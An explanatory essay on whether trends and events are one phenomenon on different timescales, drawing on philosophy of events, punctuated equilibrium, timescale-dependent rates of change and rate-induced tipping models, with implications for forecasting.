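# Trends and events as one phenomenon on different timescales, and whether the difference matters for forecasting

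## What does it mean to say that an event is a fast trend?

A trend is a change in some quantity that follows a roughly regular course over many observations, such as the rise of the average sea level. An event is a change that is over within one or a few observations and that people count as a single happening, such as an earthquake, a bankruptcy or the collapse of a bridge. Forecasters usually extend a trend along a fitted line and assign a probability to an event. Some people think this division is superficial. In their view, an event is a fast trend and a trend is a slow event, so whether a change looks gradual or sudden depends on the observer's timescale. This view has no standard text or acknowledged author, though philosophers, climate officials and writers on technology have all made similar claims.

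Official language already calls some trends events. The secretariat of the United Nations climate convention, the UNFCCC, lists sea level rise, desertification and six other gradual changes as "slow onset events". According to the UNFCCC's *Slow Onset Events*, a synopsis of a 2012 technical paper, such an event develops from small changes over many years, or from recurring events that become more frequent or more intense, whereas a rapid onset event may take days or even hours. Under this definition, each flood is an event, and a rising trend in the number of floods is also an event. The UNFCCC was still using the term in February 2025, when it issued a guide to sea level rise under the same heading. Although it calls both kinds of change events, it still distinguishes them as slow onset or rapid onset.

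People who talk about artificial intelligence also switch between "trend" and "event", often when discussing the "singularity", a supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that technological progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". Thirteen months later he told a podcast, "This is the moment", as reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Both remarks can be true, since the moment he meant can be a point on a smooth curve. But they would lead a listener to different conclusions about whether to expect a warning.

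### Three things the claim could mean

The boldest version holds that the world itself has no dividing line between trends and events, only changes that take different lengths of time. We can call this the no-difference reading.

On a perceptual reading, whether a change is a trend or an event depends on the observer. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argued for something similar in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006). He thought that people living through a great technological transition experience it as continuous, and see a break only when they look back after it is over.

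On the practical reading, gradual and sudden changes really do differ, but a forecaster can ignore the difference because it doesn't change the forecasts.

One of these readings can be true while another is false, and treating them as interchangeable causes a good deal of confusion. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to Kelly, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2006) agreed that the singularity is "not a discrete event" and that exponential growth is smooth, but denied that the smoothness makes the change any less explosive. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network doubled from 10 million nodes to 20 million. The curve had the same shape on a logarithmic plot, but the consequences were far larger. Kurzweil thus accepted that the curve has no break in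 it but still thought that a forecaster should expect an upheaval. That position is coherent even if he was wrong about the upheaval, so smoothness alone does not establish the practical reading.

### A step, an S-curve and a calendar

Three lengths of time do most of the work in sorting this out.

- Transition time is how long a change takes from near its start to near its end, for instance from 10% to 90% of the total.
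- The observation interval is the time between one look at the quantity and the next.
- Response time is how long the people affected need to notice a change and act on it. A change that takes a month is slow for a currency trader and sudden for a ministry that needs two years to draft a law.

Now let a quantity go from 0 to a final level K. If it moves in a step, it equals 0 at every moment before some date t₀ and K from t₀ onward. At no moment does it equal half of K. If it follows a logistic curve, the S-shape common in studies of growth and diffusion, its level at time t is

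y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/τ))

Here t₀ is the midpoint of the curve and τ (tau) is its width, in units of time. Solving for time shows that the curve reaches a fraction p of its final level at t₀ + τ ln(p/(1 − p)). The logarithm is ln 9, or about 2.2, for 90% and −ln 9 for 10%, so the transition from 10% to 90% takes 2τ ln 9, or about 4.4τ.

As the width τ shrinks, the logistic curve approaches the step at every date except the midpoint, where it stays at half of K. The two are not identical at any positive width. A narrow logistic is a steep but continuous change that passes quickly through every intermediate value, whereas a true jump has no intermediate values, however finely one looks.

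A logistic curve and a step also differ before the main change. Long before its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential, multiplying by about 2.7 in every period of length τ, so someone with a sensitive enough instrument could see the change coming. A step stays at zero until it happens, so there is no early growth to detect.

Suppose a change has a τ of one week, which gives it a transition time of about 4.4 weeks, or 31 days. Its midpoint falls on 1 July, and a statistician records the level every 1 January. At the first reading, less than a hundred-billionth of the change has happened, and at the next, less than a hundred-billionth remains. The yearly series therefore shows a zero followed by K, as it would after a step. A colleague who records the level daily would see a trend, with about 30 readings between 10% and 90% of the change and no daily move larger than 3.6%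 of the total.

| Observation interval | Readings between 10% and 90% | Largest possible change between neighbouring readings |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 30 or 31 | 3.6% of the total |
| One week | 4 or 5 | 24% |
| One month | usually 1 | 80% |
| One year | usually 0 | practically 100% |

For readings a time Δ apart, the largest change between neighbouring readings, as a share of the total change, is the hyperbolic tangent of Δ/(4τ). This depends only on the ratio of Δ to τ, so if the change took seven times as long and the statistician took readings a seventh as often, the table would hold the same numbers. The slogan is therefore right in one respect, since whether a series looks like a trend or an event depends on how long the change takes relative to the interval between readings, which the observer chooses.

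The other half, τ, does not depend on the observer. Moving from the daily row to the yearly row changes the label but not τ. Both statisticians, if they knew the formula, would agree that the change took about a month.

The month is itself arbitrary, since an S-curve has no first or last day. *The ‘b’s’ Knees*, David Levinson's 2026 note on logistic curves, compares several rules that researchers use to date the start and end of a transition. Each rule amounts to choosing a window of percentages around the midpoint. One uses the points where the curve's third derivative is zero, which gives a window from about 21% to 79%. Another uses the points where the tangent at the midpoint meets the floor and the ceiling, which gives about 12% to 88%. In the one-week example, the transition lasts 18 days under the third-derivative rule, 24 with a window from 15% to 85%, 28 under the tangent rule, and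 31 with the usual 10%-to-90% window. Levinson concluded that these dates usually come from convention and not from theory, and asked authors to state which convention they use.

So the choice of rule can lengthen a reported transition time by about two thirds, but it cannot turn a month into a century. It also cannot change which of two logistic transitions was faster, because every window is a fixed multiple of τ. A worse problem for the claim that an event is a fast trend is that measuring a transition time this way requires a ceiling. A quantity that grows exponentially without limit has no ceiling to reach 90% of. It has a doubling time but no transition time, and it is unclear what event it would be a slow version of.

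### Goodman's monotonous events

The closest philosophical precedent is the American philosopher Nelson Goodman's remark that "a thing is a monotonous event; an event is an unstable thing" (*The Structure of Appearance*, 1951, p. 286, quoted in Casati and Varzi's *Event Concepts*, 2008). For Goodman, objects and events both extend through time and differ in how much their successive stages vary. A stone is much the same from one minute to the next, while an explosion is not. W. V. O. Quine, another American philosopher, similarly held that objects and events are both the material that fills some region of space and time, but that events develop fast and are short-lived, while objects are firm, coherent and long-lasting.

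Quine's view also suggests why the boundaries of events can seem blurred. Pianesi and Varzi (2000), in *Events and Event Talk*, ask when exactly the industrial revolution began. A follower of Quine can reply that history contains any number of stretches with sharp boundaries, and that the phrase "industrial revolution" is too vague to pick out one of them. This reply supports the idea that people choose the boundaries of an event, but not the idea that what happens within those boundaries has no definite speed.

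Goodman's remark supports the slogan less than it seems to. He was comparing things with events, and a trend is not a thing in his sense, because it is always changing. Only the form of his argument carries over, in which an apparent difference in kind turns out to be one of degree. But a difference of degree is still a difference, and it can be as large as the one between a walking pace and the speed of a bullet.

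Philosophers who define events as changes disagree about how much of a change the definition should include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) describes the most abstract version, from Georg Henrik von Wright, in which a change is an ordered pair of an initial state and a final state. On that definition, the step and the logistic are the same change because both lead from 0 to K, and so is a version that takes a thousand years. Anthony Quinton and Lawrence Lombard gave fuller accounts, in which a change involves a kind of movement through a space of qualities. A movement has a route and a pace, so their accounts can distinguish between these changes. Anyone who says that trends and events are the same phenomenon is using something like von Wright's definition, perhaps without noticing.

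An older typology, developed by Gilbert Ryle and Zeno Vendler, suggests another objection to the claim that an event is a fast trend. Walking uphill is an activity, which has no natural end. Climbing the mountain is an accomplishment, which takes time and has an end. Reaching the top is an achievement, which is always instantaneous. A slower climber spends longer on the climb, but reaching the top still has no duration because it is the end of the climb. If some events are achievements, they are the endpoints of trends rather than fast trends. Roman Ingarden went further and reserved the word "event" for these instantaneous endings, calling everything extended in time a process. The argument's weakness is that it relies on how verbs work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have questioned whether such distinctions in language reveal distinctions in the world.

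### A dispute about the territory

The claim that an event is a fast trend appeared in almost this form in a 2020 online discussion of an essay by Sammy Martin. Martin had tried to separate two forecasts that people often conflate, that AI progress will be discontinuous and that it will be fast but continuous. A commenter doubted that the distinction was "a feature of the territory", meaning the world itself rather than our descriptions of it. The commenter argued that a computer examined closely enough is only continuous quantum wavefunctions, while on an evolutionary timescale the passage from pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instant. The commenter then asked what evidence could settle the matter if a program gained total power within a millisecond and somebody insisted afterwards that this was continuous improvement, only very fast.

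Martin mostly conceded the metaphysical point. He replied that the terms are a vague, high-level description of whether a development continues existing trends, which makes them more useful for thinking about predictions than for understanding the past. A discontinuity in this sense is a departure from an extrapolated trend, and it can happen even when a quantity passes through every intermediate value. Showing that nature contains no true jumps would therefore not refute Martin's distinction.

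One drawback, which Martin saw, is that whether an event counts as a break now depends on which trend one extrapolates. World output over the last 10,000 years roughly fits a single hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. The industrial revolution continues that curve but departs sharply from the slow growth of the preceding millennia. Two forecasters who have the same data but use different baselines will therefore disagree about whether a break occurred.

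In addition to the baseline, Martin suggested looking at how the systems themselves work. If some AI systems make a few improvements to their successors and then stop, while slightly more capable ones keep improving without help, then progress was discontinuous, however smooth the measurements look. This is the better answer to the millisecond test, because it relies on a fact about causes that doesn't depend on how often anyone took measurements. It is also in tension with his first answer, since a fact about causes is as useful for understanding the past as for predicting the future.

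### What each reading would need

The no-difference reading must mean that trends and events differ only in speed, and that nothing else depends on speed. Its defenders would have to show that apparent jumps always have intermediate values when measured finely enough, and that the same change leads to the same outcome whether it happens quickly or slowly. A single true jump would count against it, as would a system that survives a slow push but collapses under a quick one of the same size.

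The one-week example shows that the labels "trend" and "event" switch when the observation interval changes, and few would dispute this. The perceptual reading also requires that no timescale be a better standard than any other. If the changing system has its own timescale, such as the time a population takes to breed or a lake takes to recover, then "fast" can be defined relative to that timescale, without reference to an observer.

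To defend the practical reading, one would have to show that a forecaster who learned which kind of change was coming would give the same probabilities as before, and that the people relying on the forecast would do the same things at the same time. The early parts of the two curves are already some evidence against this, because a logistic curve shows signs of the change before its midpoint and a step shows none. That evidence matters only if someone takes readings often enough to detect those signs and still has time to respond.

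## Is the difference only in the eye of the observer?

In a lecture of 1860, the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer asked how nature would look to people whose inner lives ran much faster or slower than ours. His thought experiment is an argument for the perceptual reading, on which the same change is a trend to one observer and an event to another. Von Baer estimated that a person takes in between six and ten impressions a second, and that we judge all longer stretches of time by the duration of one impression. He thought this duration probably differs between animals, since a rabbit's heart beats about twice as fast as a human's and an ox's about half as fast.

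He then imagined people who live a thousand times faster than we do and are already frail at 29 days old. They could easily follow a rifle bullet with their eyes, because a bullet flying at 400 metres a second would cover only 40 centimetres in what felt to them like a second. To people a thousand times faster again, it would look almost motionless. For people who live a thousand times more slowly than we do, a year would feel like eight and three-quarter hours. They would see the grass growing, and the sun would cross the sky in about a minute and seem to leave a fiery trail.

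The American psychologist William James retold the argument in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He wrote that mushrooms shoot up so quickly that the slow being takes them for "instantaneous creations", but this is an exaggeration. His slow being has one impression for every thousand of ours, or about one every 100 seconds. A mushroom that takes eight hours to come up would give it 288 impressions, and the growth would seem to last about half a minute. It would look instantaneous to the people von Baer also imagined, who live a million times more slowly than we do and have 189 impressions a year, almost two days apart. These beings differ in their observation interval, like the statisticians who took daily and yearly readings of the same S-curve.

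James also cited the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who found that when a sight and a sound arrive almost together, people experience them either as simultaneous or as separated by an empty gap, never as a continuous passage from one to the other. So perception adds breaks of its own. But a person also has more than one timescale. In the experiments James collected, the ear could tell two electric sparks apart when they were two thousandths of a second apart, while the eye could separate at most 20 or 30 flashes a second on the same spot. Two sparks a hundredth of a second apart are therefore two events to a person's ears and one event to the same person's eyes, although there are two sparks in both cases.

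Von Baer thought that, of these views of nature, those on a longer scale come closer to the truth. The people who live for a month see the moon shrink and vanish, and conclude that the nights will stay dark for ever. A philosopher who lives for 40 minutes, born at six on a summer evening, watches the sun sink and predicts that the world will freeze within a generation or two. Both have mistaken part of a cycle for a lasting change. But von Baer's example of the very slow people counts against his conclusion, since they see the sun as a glowing arc and might never discover that it is a ball. A better conclusion is that observers miss something at every observation interval, and that records and instruments can reveal it. Von Baer noted that the month-long people could read their ancestors' reports of snow, though they might not believe them.

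### Sudden in the rock

Palaeontologists face von Baer's problem in real data. Charles Darwin expected new species to arise through long series of small changes, and he was troubled that fossils seldom showed the intermediate forms. He blamed the gaps on poor preservation. In 1972 the American palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Punctuated Equilibria* that many of the gaps were real.

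They contrasted two accounts of how species arise. In the traditional one, which they named phyletic gradualism, a whole population turns slowly and evenly into a new species. In theirs, a small population becomes isolated at the edge of its parent species' range and changes quickly while it adapts to local conditions. Once established as a species, it hardly changes again. The new species may later migrate into its parent's territory, and a sharp break in the fossil record there then marks the arrival of a species that evolved elsewhere.

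Eldredge's main example was *Phacops rana*, a trilobite whose eyes have lenses arranged in vertical columns. The oldest North American populations had 18 columns, later ones had 17, and the last had 15. In the rocks of the shallow inland seas, each form replaces the one before without intermediates. But at the eastern edge of the range, in New York, Eldredge found a sample in which some animals had all 18 columns, others had a reduced first column and a few had lost it altogether. The transition had intermediate stages, but they were confined to a small area and a thin layer of rock. When the 15-column form later spread through the inland seas, it did so in a time that was "instantaneous in terms of our biostratigraphic resolution", which means only that the spread was too fast for the rock record to resolve.

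Eldredge and Gould thought that observers also differ in what they expect to see, whatever the timescale. A scientist who expects gradual change will join scattered samples with a dotted line, and even the word "break" implies that there was something continuous to interrupt. Gould studied Bermudan land snails and concluded that, within about 300,000 years, populations that kept juvenile features into adulthood had split off from the main stock four separate times. When a measurement of the shell's opening is plotted for three of these offshoots in order of age, the values rise as if they formed a trend. But within two of the offshoots, another measurement varies against the direction of the supposed trend. Eldredge and Gould granted that neither graph could settle whether this was one lineage or three, and Gould relied on geography as well. Two people could therefore look at the same fossils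 at the same resolution and disagree about whether they were seeing one trend or three events, though the question would still have a correct answer because it is about which snails descended from which.

The British biologist Richard Dawkins argued in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that the theory of punctuated equilibrium was much less radical than its publicity suggested. According to the Bible, the Israelites took 40 years to cross some 200 miles of desert, an average of about 24 yards a day. Dawkins imagined young historians announcing, as a revolution in scholarship, that the Israelites did not pack up their tents every morning and move them 24 yards. No serious historian ever thought they did, and Dawkins held that evolutionists had never believed in a constant speed of evolution either. In his view, a change that takes tens of thousands of years looks instantaneous only in the fossil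 record.

His own figures for the human brain show how wide the range is between slow and instantaneous change. The brain grew from about 500 to 1,400 cubic centimetres in at most three million years, which is fast by evolutionary standards but averages less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. If all this growth had happened in a single burst of 10,000 years, each generation would have gained a little over two cubic centimetres, assuming four generations a century. Modern human brains range from under 1,000 to about 2,000 cubic centimetres, so nobody living through the burst would have noticed. But a palaeontologist might find small skulls in one layer, large ones in the next and nothing in between.

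Dawkins distinguished such a burst from saltation, in which a single mutation produces a new type of animal in one generation. Mutations with large effects do occur, as in fruit flies that grow legs where their antennae should be, but he argued that they play no significant role in evolution because such flies would not survive long in the wild. He also recognised that Eldredge and Gould had not proposed saltation, at least in most of their writings. An online guide, *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)*, separates two meanings of "gradual" that people in the debate had confused. One is about mode, meaning whether change happens in small steps from generation to generation, and the other is about tempo, meaning how fast it happens on the geological scale. A change can be gradual in mode and fast in tempo. Dawkins and Gould largely agreed about mode. According to Sterelny,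 in *Dawkins Vs. Gould*, both accepted that natural selection takes many generations, with significant changes in larger animals taking tens of thousands of years.

Gould told critics that speed was only part of punctuated equilibrium. The theory also holds that species stay much the same for most of their existence, which palaeontologists call stasis, and that evolutionary change occurs mainly when one lineage splits from another. Both claims were already in the 1972 paper. If the theory were only about speed, it would illustrate the slogan perfectly, because a trend on the timescale of animals' lives would look like an event in the rock.

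Gaps in the fossil record can make gradual change look like a sudden burst, because they remove the middle of it, but they cannot so easily make it look like stasis. Eldredge and Gould pointed out that a steadily changing species would still differ from one sample to the next, however large the gaps between them. In Dawkins's parable, a historian with an hourly record of the Israelites' journey would find that their marches were continuous, but also that they had camped for years in one place.

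Dawkins thought only small details of the dispute remained, but those details matter for forecasting. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing Dawkins's *Unweaving the Rainbow* in the London Review of Books, gave typical figures of perhaps 10,000 years for a species to appear and five to ten million years for it to persist largely unchanged. If a species changed steadily over ten million years, each century would bring one hundred-thousandth of the total change. If all the change came in a 10,000-year burst, about 99.9% of centuries would bring no change and each of the others would bring 1% of the total. The long-run average is the same in both cases, but in the second, a forecast of the next century based on it would be slightly too high almost every time and occasionally too low by a factor of a thousand.

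Eldredge and Gould accepted that many related lineages can move in the same direction over long periods, and saw that this was awkward for a theory in which each new species adapts to its own local conditions. They compared new species to mutations. Mutations arise independently of the direction in which selection is moving a population, and new species might likewise arise independently of the long-term direction of their group. That direction would then depend on which species survived and multiplied. A trend of this kind consists of many events, which is different from a trend and an event being one phenomenon on different timescales, because none of the events is a fast version of the trend and some go the other way.

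### Why a measured rate depends on the interval

The Israelites averaged 24 yards a day over 40 years. If they marched ten miles in one day, their average speed that day was more than 700 times as high. Both figures are correct because they are averages over different periods, so the migration has no single speed.

Geologists and biologists found the same problem in their data in the early 1980s. Peter Sadler (1981) compiled nearly 25,000 rates of sediment accumulation and found that the average rate fell as the measurement interval grew, mainly because sediment arrives in bursts. If a flood leaves ten centimetres of mud in one day and the river then stays within its banks for a century, the rate is ten centimetres a day over that day but one millimetre a year over the century, which is about 36,500 times slower. Philip Gingerich (1983) found a similar pattern in the evolution of body form.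 Rates from laboratory experiments lasting a few years were far higher than rates from fossils millions of years apart. He warned against comparing such rates without allowing for the difference in interval.

How strongly a rate depends on the interval tells us something about the process. Let x be the quantity and Δ the interval between two measurements of it. The measured rate is the size of the change divided by the interval:

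R(Δ) = |x(t + Δ) − x(t)| / Δ

If x follows a steady trend of v per unit of time, it changes by vΔ over an interval of length Δ. Dividing by Δ gives v, however long the interval is.

In a random walk, x moves by independent steps that are as likely to go up as down. The variances of independent steps add up, so if the variance is s² per unit of time, it is s²Δ after a time Δ. The typical change (strictly, the root mean square) is therefore s√Δ. Dividing by Δ gives a typical rate of s/√Δ, which falls as the interval grows because ups and downs partly cancel.

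Finally, suppose that x doesn't change, but each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The difference between two measurements has a variance of 2σ², whether they are a day or a million years apart. The typical rate is √2σ/Δ, which is inversely proportional to the interval Δ.

| Interval | Steady trend | Random walk | Pure measurement noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
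| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

*Typical measured rate, relative to its value at an interval of 1.*

Real data usually combine all three. If the parts are independent, their squares add:

R² = v² + s²/Δ + 2σ²/Δ²

At short intervals the noise term dominates, and at long enough intervals only the trend is left. Suppose a series rises by exactly 1 a month and is measured with an error whose standard deviation is 2. The typical monthly change is then √(1 + 8), or 3, while the rate measured over ten years is almost exactly 1 a month. Someone who compared last month's movement with the ten-year average could easily conclude that the pace had tripled when it hadn't changed. This is partly because the formula uses absolute values, so a fall caused by measurement error also counts as movement. If one keeps the signs and averages over many months, the errors cancel and the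 rate comes out as 1 at every interval.

### Noise or stasis?

The errors in that example were large on purpose. Brian O'Meara and Jeremy Beaulieu think that errors in real evolutionary data are large enough to produce most of the pattern that Gingerich and others found. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, reanalysed five sets of data: two on body size, including Gingerich's, and one each on mitochondrial DNA, the formation of species and recent extinctions. In all five, rates were higher over shorter intervals. They fitted each set with the equation

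r(t) = h/t + mt + b

where t is the interval, b a constant rate and m a steady rise or fall in the rate. The term h/t describes changes whose size doesn't depend on the interval, as with noise. It was positive in the best model for every data set and made up much of the fitted rate at short intervals. The other terms mattered only at long ones.

Their most persuasive test is based on an example the statistician Karl Pearson gave more than a century ago. A biologist compares the lengths of two leg bones, each divided by the length of an arm bone. Even when the bones have been shuffled between skeletons, the two ratios correlate strongly because they share a denominator. O'Meara and Beaulieu separated each evolutionary rate into an amount of change and a length of time, shuffled the amounts at random and divided again. A change in water fleas over one summer might be paired with the 98 million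 years between two dinosaurs. In the largest data set, with 5,886 observations of body size, the equation fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates. When they fitted it to shuffled data instead, it still explained 85.6% of the variation in the real rates, on average.

They also ran a control, simulating 25,000 evolutionary trees with a constant rate of branching and no measurement error. The estimated rates were flat, as expected, and fell over longer intervals only after shuffling. This makes it hard to treat the high short-term rates as evidence that evolution has sped up or works differently over short periods. This argument is weaker for the DNA data, where the shuffled data explained noticeably less than the real data. *Time dependency of foamy virus evolutionary rate estimates* (2015) describes the same decline in rates for the genes of viruses, bacteria and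 animals, and lists natural selection, changes in the organisms' biology and errors of method among the possible causes.

The word "noise" also covers real variation, not just measurement error. Among body-size rates measured over the same length of time, the typical scatter was 59% of the average. O'Meara and Beaulieu acknowledged that a figure like this doesn't separate errors from real variation, and some of the scatter must come from species that did evolve at different speeds.

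A species that fluctuates without lasting change would produce the same curve as measurement noise, which matters for punctuated equilibrium because Eldredge and Gould predicted this kind of oscillation within species. Suppose the average size of a species really does rise and fall with good and bad years, but never drifts away from a fixed value. Two samples will then differ about as much after a thousand years as after a million, so the measured rate will fall in proportion to the interval. Shuffling can't distinguish this from measurement noise, because it only breaks the link between the amount of change and the time elapsed, and neither case has such a link. Measuring the same specimens repeatedly would help, since it would show how much of the scatter comes from the measuring.

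*Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* (2021) gives some support to the second possibility. According to the paper, the amount of change often doesn't depend on the time elapsed on timescales shorter than the life of a species, but among species it often grows as it would under Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. This pattern fits long stasis within species and change between them, though other histories could produce it too.

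Whatever the cause, the remedy is to compare rates over equal intervals. O'Meara and Beaulieu cite a study of bird extinctions that used rolling 100-year windows and, contrary to the usual pattern, did not find the highest rate in the present. The choice of cases would also push up short-term rates, even if every measurement were perfect, because biologists studying short periods tend to pick populations in which they already expect a visible change.

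Observers can choose the interval, but not how the measured rate depends on it. Someone who measures a random walk every day will get a much higher rate than someone who measures it every century, but both rates will fit the same relationship, in which the rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the interval.

### Fast compared with what?

The perceptual argument shows that "fast" needs a comparison, but not that the result depends on who makes it. By Nagel's figures, a species appears in 0.1% to 0.2% of the time it then persists. Someone who lives for 29 days and someone who lives for 80,000 years would experience these periods very differently, but they would calculate the same ratio from the same records. They would also agree that the sun rises about 365 times between one spring and the next. Even in relativity, where moving clocks run slow, two processes that travel together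 slow down by the same factor.

Eldredge and Gould relied on a ratio of this kind from the beginning. They wrote that most change takes place in a short time relative to the total duration of a species. Finer dating could refute this claim, but changing the units of time would not affect it.

A similar point holds when the timescale itself is in dispute. Biologists disagree by well over 100 million years about when the first animals appeared. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* (2026) estimates how fast early animals changed in form under three alternative chronologies. The estimates depend on the chronology but follow broadly the same course in all three. The rate rises gradually from a low point in the middle of the Ediacaran, the last period before the Cambrian, peaks near the boundary between the two and then drops steeply. Because this burst appears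 under all three chronologies, it is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them.

However, the ratio of two rates is only well defined if both use the same interval. For two steady trends, or for two random walks, the ratio is the same at every interval. But a random walk can outpace a trend over a week and fall behind it over a year, so which is faster depends on the period. Observers who use the same period should get the same answer.

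We still have to choose whether to compare speeds in years or in generations. Sterelny notes that bacteria reproduce so quickly that drug resistance outpaces new drugs. At one division an hour, a year contains nearly 9,000 bacterial generations, while the imaginary 10,000-year burst in human brain size took only 400 generations. Resistance that took a year to evolve would be much faster than that burst when measured in years, but much slower when measured in generations. A company developing a new antibiotic should count in years, because its own work takes years. A biologist who wants to know how many rounds of selection produced the resistance should count generations.

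## Can the speed of a change alter its outcome?

A diver who rises slowly from 40 metres usually reaches the surface unharmed, but one who passes through the same depths in a minute may get decompression sickness, because the pressure falls faster than the body can get rid of dissolved nitrogen. The outcome depends on the speed of the ascent relative to the body's own processes, so it would not change if everything, including breathing and circulation, ran twice as fast.

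When a change speeds up, whatever has to keep up with it usually doesn't speed up too, so the speed of the change can affect what happens next whether or not anyone is watching. This is a serious problem for the view that fast and slow are only a matter of perception.

### A system with a speed limit

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, showed how this works with a short equation. Let x be the state of a system and L an outside condition that affects it:

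dx/dt = (x + L)² − m

Here m is a positive constant. While L stays fixed, x stops changing at two values, −L − √m and −L + √m. Between them the right-hand side is negative, so x falls towards the lower value, which is a stable resting state. The upper value is a threshold above which x grows without limit.

Now let L rise steadily at a rate r. Both values move down at that rate, and the gap between them stays at 2√m. No level of L is dangerous in itself, and an engineer who tested the system at one fixed level after another would pass it every time. To see whether x can keep up, substitute y = x + L, which measures the state relative to the moving conditions. The rate of change of y is that of x plus that of L, so

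dy/dt = y² − (m − r)

This equation has a stable resting state only while the drift r is below m. With m = 1 and a drift of 0.9, y settles at −√0.1, or about −0.32, instead of the −1 it would have if L stood still, so the system lags behind the changing conditions but keeps following them. With a drift of 1.1, the equation becomes dy/dt = y² + 0.1, which is always positive, and a system that starts at rest reaches infinity in about 9 units of time. Mathematicians call this rate-induced tipping.

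Speeding up everything equally would still not change the outcome. If x and L both ran twice as fast, the drift would rise from 0.9 to 1.8, but the speed limit would also rise, from 1 to 2. If only L ran twice as fast, the drift would be 1.8 while the limit stayed at 1, and the system would run away. Von Baer's people, whose lives last a month, would see the same collapse.

The outcome depends on how far L moves as well as how fast. If L stops before x passes the point of no return, x can still recover. For a system that starts at rest with m = 1, solving the equation gives the following limits.

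| Speed of L | Distance L can move before recovery becomes impossible |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| Instantaneous | 2 |

A shift of 3 is therefore safe at a speed of 2 and fatal at a speed of 5, although L starts and ends at the same values in both cases. A shift of less than 2 is safe at any speed. The speed limit also depends on where the system starts. By Ashwin and colleagues' formula, a system left at y = 0.5 by an earlier shock has a speed limit of only 0.75, so a drift of 0.9 would be fatal.

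They also ran a toy model of a planet's climate, in which colder conditions make the surface reflect more sunlight. They moved the reflectivity settings from one fixed set of values to another along an S-shaped logistic curve. The temperature returned to its resting state when the transition from 10% to 90% took 24.4 years, but ran away when the transition took 23.1 years. On von Wright's definition of a change as a pair of initial and final states, the settings underwent the same change both times. The model is too crude to give a speed limit for the real climate, but it shows that two smooth curves with the same endpoints can lead to different outcomes.

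So the no-difference reading, on which trends and events differ in speed and nothing else depends on speed, is false for systems like these. Several papers extend the result to extinction. In *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), two populations keep up with a change at a rate of 0.01 but die out at a rate of 0.03. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, a species whose habitat moves far enough will survive some speeds of movement and not others. These results come from mathematical models and don't show how many real populations are close to such a limit.

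### Is faster always worse?

*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) compares rate-induced tipping to a landscape that shifts while the system stays roughly where it was. A ball in a valley rolls along with it if the valley moves slowly, but ends up on the far side of a ridge if the valley moves too quickly. For a ball at rest, a single critical speed separates these outcomes. If the ball is already rolling back and forth, the outcome also depends on where it is when the valley moves. In a chaotic system, one can only give a probability of tipping at each speed.

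A faster change can even prevent tipping. In the model studied in *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (2026), the system always keeps up with changing conditions below one critical rate and always tips above a second, higher one. Between the two, the outcome switches back and forth as the rate rises, in a pattern that repeats at ever finer scales. Ashwin and colleagues described a simpler case, in which conditions pass through a range where the system's resting state is unstable. If they pass through slowly, the system has time to leave that state, but a fast passage may end before the system has moved far.

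A forecaster therefore can't assume that a slower change is safer. The outcome depends on how fast the change happens relative to how fast the system responds, and sometimes also on the exact path the change takes.

### Slow causes with sudden effects

Conditions changed too fast for the system in the examples so far, but a very slow change can also cause a sudden collapse. In the same equation, L can stay at zero while m falls, as a lake's ability to stay clear might fall while fertiliser washes into it year after year. As m falls, the resting state at −√m and the point of no return at +√m move towards each other, meet when m reaches zero and then vanish. This is a fold bifurcation, the standard mathematical model of a threshold crossing, in which a gradually changing cause has a sudden effect once it passes a critical value.

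Suppose m starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 per unit of time. It reaches zero after 100 units, by which time x has risen only from −1 to about −0.16. About 11 units later, x reaches infinity. If m falls 10,000 times more slowly, it takes a million units to reach zero, but x reaches infinity only about 234 units after that. In both cases, x takes roughly one unit to rise from 1 to infinity.

The speed of that final rise comes from the system itself, so making the cause slower hardly affects it. The collapse and the decline in m are changes in different quantities, so the collapse isn't a speeded-up version of the decline. Anyone who calls them one phenomenon on two timescales has to explain why stretching the decline 10,000-fold leaves the end of the collapse as abrupt as before. Thresholds matter in technology too, for instance when a missile's range grows until it reaches an enemy's capital.

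### How much warning does slower recovery give?

As m falls, x also takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Near the resting state, a disturbance shrinks at a rate of 2√m, which approaches zero at the fold. If small random shocks keep arriving, each one lingers and adds to the next, so the variance of x grows. Successive readings also resemble each other more, which statisticians measure as autocorrelation. For small shocks, the standard formulas give these values:

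| m | Recovery rate | Variance, relative to m = 1 | Correlation between readings one unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.82 |

Most of the warning comes late. The variance has only doubled by the time m has fallen three quarters of the way to zero. The signs are also easy to miss if readings are far apart. At m = 0.01, two readings ten units apart would have a correlation of only 0.14, the same as readings one unit apart in the healthy system.

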